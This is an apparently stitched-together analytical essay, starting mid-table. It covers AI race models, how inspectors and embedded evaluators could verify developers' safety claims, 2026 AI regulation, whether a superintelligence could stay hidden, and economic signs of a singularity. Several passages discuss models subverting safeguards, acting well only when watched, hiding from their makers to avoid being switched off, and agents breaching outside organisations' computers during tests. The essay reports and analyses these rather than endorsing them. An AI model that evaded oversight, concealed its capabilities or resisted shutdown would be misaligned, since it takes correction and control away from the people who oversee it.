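| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model of a race to build AI, more enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does. Information also increases it, because a team that knows its position in the race can tell when it needs to cut corners. The race is safest when no team knows its own capabilities or its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to reality at the time, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

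There are two exceptions. First, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. At an M of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Second, when M and enmity are both low, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each team to know only its own. With two teams, an M of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, sharing this knowledge cuts the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%.

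Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects. A plan for a pivotal act would work against this, because a team that expects the winner to disable its rivals' computers would see losing as much worse. In the table, raising the enmity between two fully informed teams from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%.

### Does the real race look like this?

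According to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development, because those tools don't yet exist.

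Anthropic gave an example of this pressure in February, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing more dangerous models, dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the model's formula s = Δ/e, in which the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead.

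Other events fit the model of competing teams less well. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. In November, it said in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The model of competing teams can't represent a company that changes its mind after learning something alarming, because its teams know the exact risk from the beginning.

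Amodei also argues that safety can help a company compete. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy those practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join.

The race model can include this effect. Suppose a team regains half the score it gives up for safety, so that its score is c − s/2. Doubling every score gives 2c − s without changing who wins, so the effect is the same as doubling M. For five bitter rivals that know only their own capabilities, raising M from 2 to 4 reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 33%. However, nobody has measured how much developers really regain.

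In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. If the leading company's safety practices are the best available but still inadequate, he argues, getting everyone to copy them does little to make up for a faster race. The model leaves out this effect because its teams are already in the race and compete only for first place.

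### What could an inspector verify?

If developers agreed to slow down or limit what their AIs do, each would want to know that the others were complying. OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards.

Computing power is the easiest thing to observe. Large AI models need enormous numbers of chips, which need buildings and electricity that an inspector can find and measure. But the amount of computing power used to make an AI indicates only roughly how capable it is, and not whether it has an impact limit.

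OpenAI proposes a more direct measure of capability called perplexity, which describes how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI published its own results, although they were commercially sensitive, as a first step towards a common measure. Under its proposal, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

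In the race model, such openness can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Companies already know a good deal about their own capabilities, so publication moves them from the table's fourth column to its fifth. For two bitter rivals with M at 2, this raises the risk from 33% to 42%, but when M and enmity are both low, it reduces the risk. However, the model covers only competition without an agreement. Companies that want to agree on a threshold need to know when someone reaches it, and that knowledge may be worth the extra pressure.

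An inspector can't tell what an AI is trying to do from its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, because a model with a strong impact penalty could predict text as well as a model with none. An inspector can also watch how a model behaves in tests, but one that avoids damage may have a limited objective or may have realised that it was being watched.

If a developer wrote U = u − μR into an ordinary program, an inspector could look up μ, but a trained neural network's objective is spread over billions of numbers that researchers can't yet read reliably. Even an honest developer therefore can't prove that its AI has adopted the penalty it was trained on. An inspector can only check the training process and look for signs that something has gone wrong.

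Amodei wants embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with about the same access as an employee. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to match it.

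OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to put a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward the models for subverting safeguards.
- Demanding tests do not cause them to do so.
- They have not tried to do so during internal use.
- If a model were reasoning about subversion, the company could detect it.

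These claims are much easier to investigate than a model's objective, and they would help a rival decide whether to trust OpenAI. But the first three could be true of a model that has a dangerous objective and hasn't yet found a good opportunity to act on it. The fourth matters most for such a model, but OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

The evaluators are also limited in what they may see and say. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of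 organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He thinks companies are reluctant to give full access partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

An inspector would find it easier to check the controls around an AI. If a company promised that none of its agents could take an irreversible action without a person's approval, the inspector could read the list of permissions, try a forbidden action and examine the records. This would work whatever the model's objective was, as long as the AI couldn't get around the controls or alter the records. It is a realistic way to inspect today's agents, but it would be much less reassuring for a superintelligence.

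### What the rules of 2026 limit

In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Seventeen days later, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes an accord with four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure that any problems are fixed. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits while meeting very different standards.

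One clause comes close to limiting an AI's footprint. It calls for the companies to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This directly restricts what an AI does to the world outside its task, and a breach could often be detected. But the clause covers only one kind of side effect. An agent that deletes the wrong customer's records through an account it is allowed to use might not violate it.

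The laws mostly prescribe procedures as well. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Illinois has a law on audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for that law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He fears that a company could meet a requirement to write risk reports without taking them seriously.

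Amodei's essay of November 2026 goes further and proposes five principles for a US law: risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of progress. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block a model's training, release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

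Anthropic has adopted a much shorter waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

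Häggström supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. The voluntary 14-day waits would then total 84 days. The waits in Amodei's proposed law would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or two that he says in his September essay could greatly reduce the danger. His own figures therefore suggest that the voluntary version would provide too little time.

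OpenAI's proposal would limit how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people, and would raise the limit as safety techniques improve. This might prevent the most extreme outcomes, but it doesn't limit the AI's footprint. A modestly intelligent AI can still do irreversible damage if somebody gives it control of a bank's payment system.

None of these measures limits the total effect of many AIs. To prevent the hundred irrigation AIs from emptying the river, an authority would have to set a limit for the whole river and divide it among them, as governments do with fishing quotas. That is possible for water because people can measure the total. It would be much harder for impact in general, since researchers still disagree about how to measure the impact of one AI.

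### Developers outside the agreement

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios column, reports that Amodei's campaign had produced no new laws and no real enforcement by early December. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than the makers of small specialised models. Amodei would apply his law only to frontier companies, which partly answers the objection but leaves smaller developers outside the rules.

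Footprint limits would be hard to enforce on open-weight models, because anyone can download one, remove the checks around its tools and retrain it to be less cautious. No inspector can monitor every copy, so a limit lasts only as long as each user wants to keep it. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

Waiting could also use up much of a short lead. If a 90-day wait delayed the leaders' next model by the full 90 days, competitors that didn't wait could close three quarters of the four-month gap in one generation. The loss would probably be smaller, since the leaders could continue their other research and some of the followers learn from the leaders' models. But a company that expects to lose most of its lead has a strong reason to ask for an exception. Amodei concludes that compliance has to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine,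 because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

A US law wouldn't bind developers in other countries. Amodei opposes a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In the race model, this counts as a high level of enmity. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline lets either government warn the other after something has gone wrong, but not inspect the other's models beforehand.

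## Could a hidden superintelligence exist without our knowing?

If no inspector can see inside every laboratory, somebody could in principle build a superintelligence in secret. The machine might also hide from its builders that it is superintelligent. A few writers suggest that one of these has already happened.

Vernor Vinge thought a singularity would be hard to miss. The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be 'very obvious'* (2011) reports his answer to an interviewer who asked how people would know they had passed through one. He said things would happen in the real world that no human could explain, or you would meet people who said it had happened and who could outperform you in everything you did. He joked that if there had been no singularity by 2070, its enthusiasts would still be telling everyone, "It happened and you never noticed it!"

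In *time will tell*, Richard Marshall suggested to Vinge that the singularity might have happened last Tuesday without making any difference that people could see, just as billions of ants live alongside us without noticing us. Vinge replied that it would be "strikingly evident" even if the comparison with ants was a good one. An ant can hardly miss the concrete on top of its nest, even if it has no idea what a city is.

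Vinge's answer depended partly on where the superhuman intelligence came from. If people enhanced their own minds with computers, they might wake up with a proof of the Riemann conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, that seemed as obvious as balancing a chequebook. He granted that a superintelligence that was purely a machine might be harder to notice, especially if it wanted to hide, though he saw no strong reason why it would.

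George Dvorsky described a hidden superintelligence in 2013, in Gizmodo's *7 Totally Unexpected Outcomes That Could Follow the Singularity*. A singleton is a single agent or body with the highest level of control over the world, and Dvorsky's "invisible singleton" is an AI that has this control without anybody knowing. It would use surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind-control technology to remove threats to its supremacy. Dvorsky called this conceivable but did not argue that it was likely. Taylor goes further in *Maybe the Singularity is Already Here*, where he suspects that AIs already own and run some hedge funds. He gives no example and says only that he can't think of a reason why it would be impossible.

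### A theorem about recognising intelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gave a more rigorous argument that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". The argument rests on Rice's theorem, which covers any property that depends on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

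A perfect detector of superintelligence seems to be impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar argument about detecting whether a program will harm people. Given any program T, one can write a new program that runs T to the end and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T eventually stops. A perfect harm detector could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The same argument seems to apply if the new program displays superintelligence instead of doing harm.

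Fox (2024) disputes this use of Rice's theorem in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He finds that the theorem can't in general be used to settle whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent or contained, so it may still be possible to decide.

Even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right, their result has little bearing on a hidden superintelligence. It rules out a method that works on every possible program, but people only need to recognise the one that exists. It also assumes that the examiner can read the program. If the superintelligence is hidden, nobody knows there is a program to examine, so the evidence would have to come from its effects on the world.

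### How much does silence count?

Bayes' rule shows how far the absence of such evidence should change anyone's mind. Let p be the probability, before looking, that a hidden superintelligence exists. Let q be the chance that people would see nothing odd if it did, and r the chance that they would see nothing odd if it didn't. Once they have looked and seen nothing odd, the probability becomes

pq / (pq + (1 − p)r)

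Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 and r is 99%, since the world occasionally produces something baffling without any help. These figures are only for illustration:

| Chance that the machine would go unnoticed (q) | Probability that it exists, after nothing odd |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in 99,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 990 |

Finding no signs of a superintelligence almost rules out one that would probably have left them. But if the world would look exactly the same with or without the machine, finding no signs leaves the probability that it exists at the prior, the probability people assigned before they looked.

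In the last row of the table, silence slightly raises the probability of a perfectly quiet machine. Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) discusses a notorious argument with similar reasoning. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it as evidence that a secret network was waiting to act. But a country with no such network is at least as likely to see no sabotage, so the silence could not support his conclusion. Silence is evidence for a hidden agent only if the agent makes the world quieter than it would otherwise be. In the table, even that raises the probability by only about 1%.

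A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* separated Warren's hypothesis into an active network and one that was lying low. Silence is evidence against an active network, but it doesn't help distinguish a quiet network from no network. The quiet network also starts with a lower probability than "some network exists", because it is only one way that could be true.

The same holds for a superintelligence. Suppose nine tenths of the original 1 in 1,000 belongs to machines with a q of 1% and one tenth to quiet machines with a q of 99%. After nothing odd happens, the total falls to about 1 in 9,200, and the quiet machines make up 92% of it. Anyone who still believes in a hidden superintelligence therefore has more reason to favour the version that no observation can test. Vinge expected a similar shift, telling Marshall that a long-term rise in claims of an invisible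 singularity would probably be a defence by enthusiasts who had no singularity to show.

Nobody knows the value of q. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) asks whether, once a superintelligence is running, people should expect immediate changes to their surroundings or none, whether the effects would be local or distant, and whether events might be too fast, or people too slow, for anyone to notice. It concludes that these questions don't yet have answers. Real observers are far less capable than Armstrong's ideal examiner, which raises q, but the difficulty of erasing every trace of a large act lowers it.

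The same calculation applies to Vinge's first sign. If people see something nobody can explain, a noisy machine with a q of 1% is 99 times more likely than an ordinary world to have produced it. That raises the probability of such a machine from 1 in 1,000 to about 9%, which still leaves odds of ten to one that the cause is something else. His second sign would be much stronger evidence, since ordinary worlds don't contain people who can outperform everyone at everything.

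### The zoo hypothesis

Astronomers have argued for half a century about a similar problem, Fermi's paradox, which is that intelligent life ought to be common in such a large and old universe, yet nobody has seen any sign of it. Vinge called the paradox the spatial analogue of the singularity in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*. In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed the "zoo hypothesis", that extraterrestrials exist and are deliberately hiding from us.

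Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, divide this idea into a testable and an untestable version. In the testable one, alien probes between one and ten metres across are in the Solar System, and people haven't found them because they haven't looked closely enough. Suppose the chance of a probe in some region is 50% to begin with. If a search covers a share f of the region in enough detail and finds nothing, the probability that the region is empty rises to

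1 / (2 − f)

If a search of half the region finds no probe, the probability that none is there rises from 50% to about 67%. If a search of the whole region finds none, it rises to 100%. A search too coarse to show a probe leaves the probability at 50%, however much of the region it covers. The untestable version assumes aliens advanced enough to evade any search. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu compare belief in such aliens to a religious faith, and they set this version aside because they can't rule it out.

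The main objection to the zoo hypothesis is that it requires every civilisation to keep the secret. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, sees no reason why many different civilisations would all obey the same rule. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, concludes that the hypothesis needs one early, long-lived civilisation to have gained control over all the others, which he considers improbable. A group of hidden superintelligences would face a similar problem. If ten of them each had an independent 90% chance of staying unnoticed, the chance that all ten would do so is about 35%. Dvorsky's singleton avoids this problem because it has no rivals, but it must have gained control of the world without anybody noticing.

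A second objection to the zoo hypothesis has less force against a hidden AI. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) objects that the hypothesis gives humans a central role, "otherwise what would They be hiding from?" A civilisation that can cross the galaxy has little to fear from us, but a new AI might have a good deal to fear because it runs on computers that people own and can switch off.

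A system could also stay hidden without deciding to. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) suggests that evolution could favour inconspicuous civilisations whether or not they chose to be so. Developers apply a similar filter when they retrain or withdraw AI systems they catch misbehaving, which leaves in use both the systems that behave well and those whose misbehaviour nobody has caught.

Crawford suggests that one way to test for hidden aliens is to search lunar soil for micron-sized fragments of unusual alloys. Any spacefaring civilisation produces debris, and the light of its star would push the smallest specks into interstellar space, where even a very careful civilisation might be unable to collect them. Some could have landed on the Moon. For a hidden AI, the nearest equivalent to this debris is the equipment it runs on.

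### Chips, power and people

Fox points out that a machine is bound by the laws of physics, however intelligent it is. It needs hardware to run on, and today's most capable models need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train. A hidden superintelligence would therefore require either a secret data centre or the secret use of a known one.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well inspectors could find a hidden data centre. It measures the data centre's size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The last column below shows roughly how long a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That run size is the upper limit in two of the international agreements the paper reviews.

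| H100s or equivalent | Power | How visible the site is | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | difficult to conceal | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | large water-cooled chillers, which satellites can usually pick out | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, much like those on other buildings | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | fits in a 12-metre container | 800 years |

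On these figures, a site small enough to avoid detection by satellite is too slow to train a very large model. However, some of the proposed agreements set much lower limits, on the assumption that a smaller run could already be dangerous. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take the 10,000-chip site about a month. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so the smallest site that could train a dangerous model shrinks every year. And a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so a stolen copy could operate from a much smaller site than the one that produced it.

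The estimate that satellites can usually find a 10 MW site rests on a single analysis and assumes that the owners aren't trying to hide it. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. An owner could put one underground. It would still need electricity, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate more than the 130 MW that 100,000 H100s draw. A state could therefore generate the power secretly, though this is much less plausible for a private group.

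The chips are easier to trace because so few companies can make them. One firm, TSMC, produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though it is ten times the size of the biggest site in the table.

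Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell us what it is used for. Epoch AI has located the buildings for only about 15% of the chips, and even a satellite photograph of the right building doesn't show which program is running inside. The physical evidence is therefore strong against a superintelligence built by an unknown group in a cellar, but much weaker against one built in secret by a company that already has a hundred thousand chips.

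AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* warns that secretly developing AGI (an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) would make it easier to lose control of the system and would concentrate power in a few hands. A commenter replying to *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* doubts that a secret project could get far ahead. The commenter argues that such a powerful system would be so valuable that many competitors would be pursuing it, and that pulling ahead in secret would require a sudden jump rather than the steady acceleration they expected.

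Staff could also expose a secret project, since a large one needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed hidden from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies. The answer to this section's question therefore depends partly on who "our" includes, because a superintelligence could be hidden from nearly everyone while a few hundred people and at least one foreign government knew where it was.

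### Would it have a reason to hide?

A machine that hides from its makers needs a motive as well as the means. Vinge could imagine AIs wanting a very visible "human affairs department", presumably because it is easier to get things from people by asking or trading.

A superintelligence's most obvious motive for hiding is to avoid being switched off, and that motive is strongest while people can still stop it. Dvorsky's singleton would be past that point, so it would be going to great trouble to avoid a threat it had already overcome. The machine therefore has most reason to hide shortly after it first becomes capable, when it is least able to hide. It might stay hidden later if secret control took less effort than open conflict, but that depends on its goals, which nobody can say much about.

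Most goals would also make hiding difficult. A machine trying to maximize paperclips or computing power would need a great deal of energy and material. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes an argument about what people could infer from a giant alien machine. If they saw superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables moved electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for. Gathering energy on a large scale would look like the work of an intelligence whatever its purpose. To stay hidden for long, a superintelligence would have to pursue a goal that takes few resources or delay gathering them.

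A hidden superintelligence is improbable partly because few goals favour hiding. Developers who trained a superintelligence on the undetectability criterion would give it one of those goals.

### Skill that people can't measure

A superintelligence might also escape notice without hiding, because nobody recognised how capable it was. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim argues that people usually test AI systems against human answers, and that this stops working once the systems are better than the humans.

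His first example is chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a program's moves, and for decades their grades would have matched its real strength. By the late 1990s, their grades would no longer have been reliable, because the moves they preferred weren't always the ones that won. A grandmaster who plays a modern program can't necessarily tell whether it is slightly or overwhelmingly better. People know only because programs play each other, and those games show that machines took about another decade after Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to become far stronger than the best humans.

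Most skills can't be tested in a contest like a chess match. Manheim imagines an AI that finds cancers on scans where no doctor can see anything. Suppose 100 patients in a test have cancer and the doctors who prepared the answers spotted 90 of them. An AI that finds all 100 would be marked down for ten "false alarms", while one that copies the doctors would get a perfect score. Somebody could discover the error by checking a year later whether those ten patients had fallen ill, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. Superior skill at choosing treatments is even harder to detect, because if the AI recommends a drug that doctors think is wrong, they will refuse to give it and nobody will find out that it would have worked.

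Even a measurable result may not show how good a system is. Manheim says self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers. But they keep to the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they could drive safely at twice that speed.

This seems right for individual skills, so q could be high for a system that excels only at something like diagnosis. It is less convincing for a superintelligence, which would exceed people in many fields, including some that are easy to check. People can verify a mathematical proof they could never have found, and they can count the games a chess program wins. To go unrecognised in all of the easily checked fields, the machine would have to hold back deliberately, which would require a motive after all.

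### How long AI actions have gone unnoticed

People have been slow to notice what much weaker systems did. In 2026 models from two leading developers broke into the computers of other organisations during tests:

| Incident | Took place | Developer learned of it | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | the attack on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it |
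| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | in tests going back to April | by 30 July | 30 July |

OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The public knew about the Hugging Face attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Detection therefore requires someone to notice an effect and also work out that an AI caused it. A superintelligence that stole money or altered records might leave plenty of evidence, but investigators might spend months looking for a human criminal. In terms of Bayes' rule, an event counts as odd only if people have no ordinary explanation for it, and they could easily attribute these crimes to human hackers.

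Anthropic's disclosure came three to four months after the earliest test. These models were running in evaluations that their own developers had set up, so their actions should have been easier to trace than those of a machine nobody knew about.

Such a table can include only actions that somebody has discovered. An AI action from July 2026 that stays hidden for two years can't be counted until 2028, so the known delays are probably shorter than the typical ones. They are also no basis for estimating how many actions remain undiscovered. But they do suggest that a few months without a discovery are weak evidence that nothing happened recently. Even a careless superintelligence that began running last week would probably still be unnoticed.

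## What evidence would show that a singularity had begun?

Even if a superintelligence did not try to hide, people could disagree about whether a singularity had begun, because they use the word for different events. Some mean Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines no longer need people to design better ones. Others, like Vinge, mean a point beyond which people can't predict the future, and economists mean a break in the trend of economic growth. Each would need different evidence, and one could happen without the others.

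Only the economic version of the singularity has a numerical threshold. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017; final version 2021) puts it at the point where the economy grows by more than 20% a year. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses 30% for "explosive growth", and notes that income per head in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, at 20% in less than four years, and at 30% in about two years and eight months.

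Good's version depends on how much progress speeds up further progress. If a technology at level A improves at a speed proportional to A raised to the power ε, then growth is exponential when ε is 1, and every doubling takes the same time. If ε is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so growth slows. If ε is 1.5, each doubling takes only about 0.7 times as long as the last, so a first doubling that took a year would be followed by infinitely many more within the next two and a half years.

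*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that keeps getting faster even if people add no more researchers, chips or other outside inputs. This condition is more useful than a mathematical singularity because no real quantity becomes infinite. The paper disagrees with I. J. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. It argues that useful ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

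### Has it already happened?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a half-serious blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. By then, he wrote, technology had grown exponentially in ways that even geniuses failed to foresee, transformed human life, and removed old limits of space and time. It had also produced markets and bureaucracies, which are vast, inhuman systems for processing information.

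The industrial revolution fits Vinge's definition quite well. It fits the economic one if any lasting change in the growth rate counts, but growth of 2% a year is only a tenth of Nordhaus's threshold. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* discusses the economist Robin Hanson's view that history is a sequence of growth modes, so a faster one may still be ahead. The industrial revolution doesn't fit Good's definition at all, because engineers still had to design each better engine, and Shalizi himself says markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way people are.

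Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, holds that no past transition was a strict singularity, because people eventually brought each one under control with new norms and institutions. This answers Shalizi only in hindsight, since people living through a transition couldn't have applied the test before those institutions existed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, placed the event much later. He wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He conceded that AI did not yet rewrite its own code without help, but called its contribution to research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) reported heated debate about the claim on social media.

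Altman also argued that the singularity would arrive bit by bit, along a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks this way from every point on it, so a person in 1900 or 1960 could have said the same. The impression that progress is about to rise steeply is therefore no evidence that anything has just begun.

By the summer of 2026, other executives were making similar claims. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted Altman ("We are now, like, in the singularity"), Elon Musk ("We are in the Singularity") and Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, who said we were in its "foothills". Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, a much weaker condition than Good's. It also noted that people still chose the research goals, checked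 the results and ran the computers.

These statements are weak evidence, because the speakers run companies that benefit when investors expect enormous progress. They might have said the same if progress had been merely fast. One of Altman's forecasts also counts against Vinge's version of the singularity, in which progress becomes impossible to predict. In 2025 he expected systems that could produce novel insights to arrive in 2026. In August 2026, according to Axios, his company, OpenAI, said that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. If the company was right, Altman had predicted the next year's progress fairly well, which should not have been possible if Vinge's singularity had begun.

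### The reply from Sydney

Experts at the University of Sydney answered Altman within a week in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argue that today's AI does not improve itself and that nobody can meaningfully say it surpasses human intelligence.

Their first argument is that a language model is frozen once its training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, learned nothing from the attack. This is correct, but Good's explosion doesn't require any machine to change itself. An engineer who never learned anything new could still design a better machine, and that machine could design the next.

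The experts have a stronger point about who runs the process. They accept that AI models generate training data, tune prompts and write code for the systems around them, but say that people start and direct every round of this work. That autumn, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. The experts were right that the loop was not closed, but METR also found that AI's help had made the company's progress considerably faster. The experts' answer therefore fits Good's singularity better than it fits the one Axios described.

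The last argument is that human and machine intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract and fails at things any child can do, so the experts think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. If that is right, no evidence could show that machines had overtaken us in general. Good's definition avoids this problem. His ultraintelligent machine must surpass people at every intellectual activity, so a machine that fails at a child's task doesn't qualify, and testers can compare people and machines on one activity at a time.

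### Signs in the economy

Nordhaus's central idea is that cheap computing transforms the economy only if it can replace other things. People need food, and factories need labour, energy and materials. If information can't easily substitute for these, they remain scarce, and further falls in the price of computing eventually make no difference. If it can, production shifts towards the inputs that improve fastest, and growth speeds up.

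He looked for this shift in American data, mostly up to about 2015. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which began publishing in June 2026, repeats three of his six tests and adds others:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | ambiguous | not tracked |
| Productivity growth accelerates | no | neutral |
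| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | yes, but about 100 years away | strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | no | not tracked |
| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | yes, but more than 100 years away | two measures mild, one strong |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | no | not tracked |

Of Stanford's 12 indicators, seven were neutral, three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Output, productivity and energy use were growing at close to their usual rates, though electricity generation had risen slightly faster than normal.

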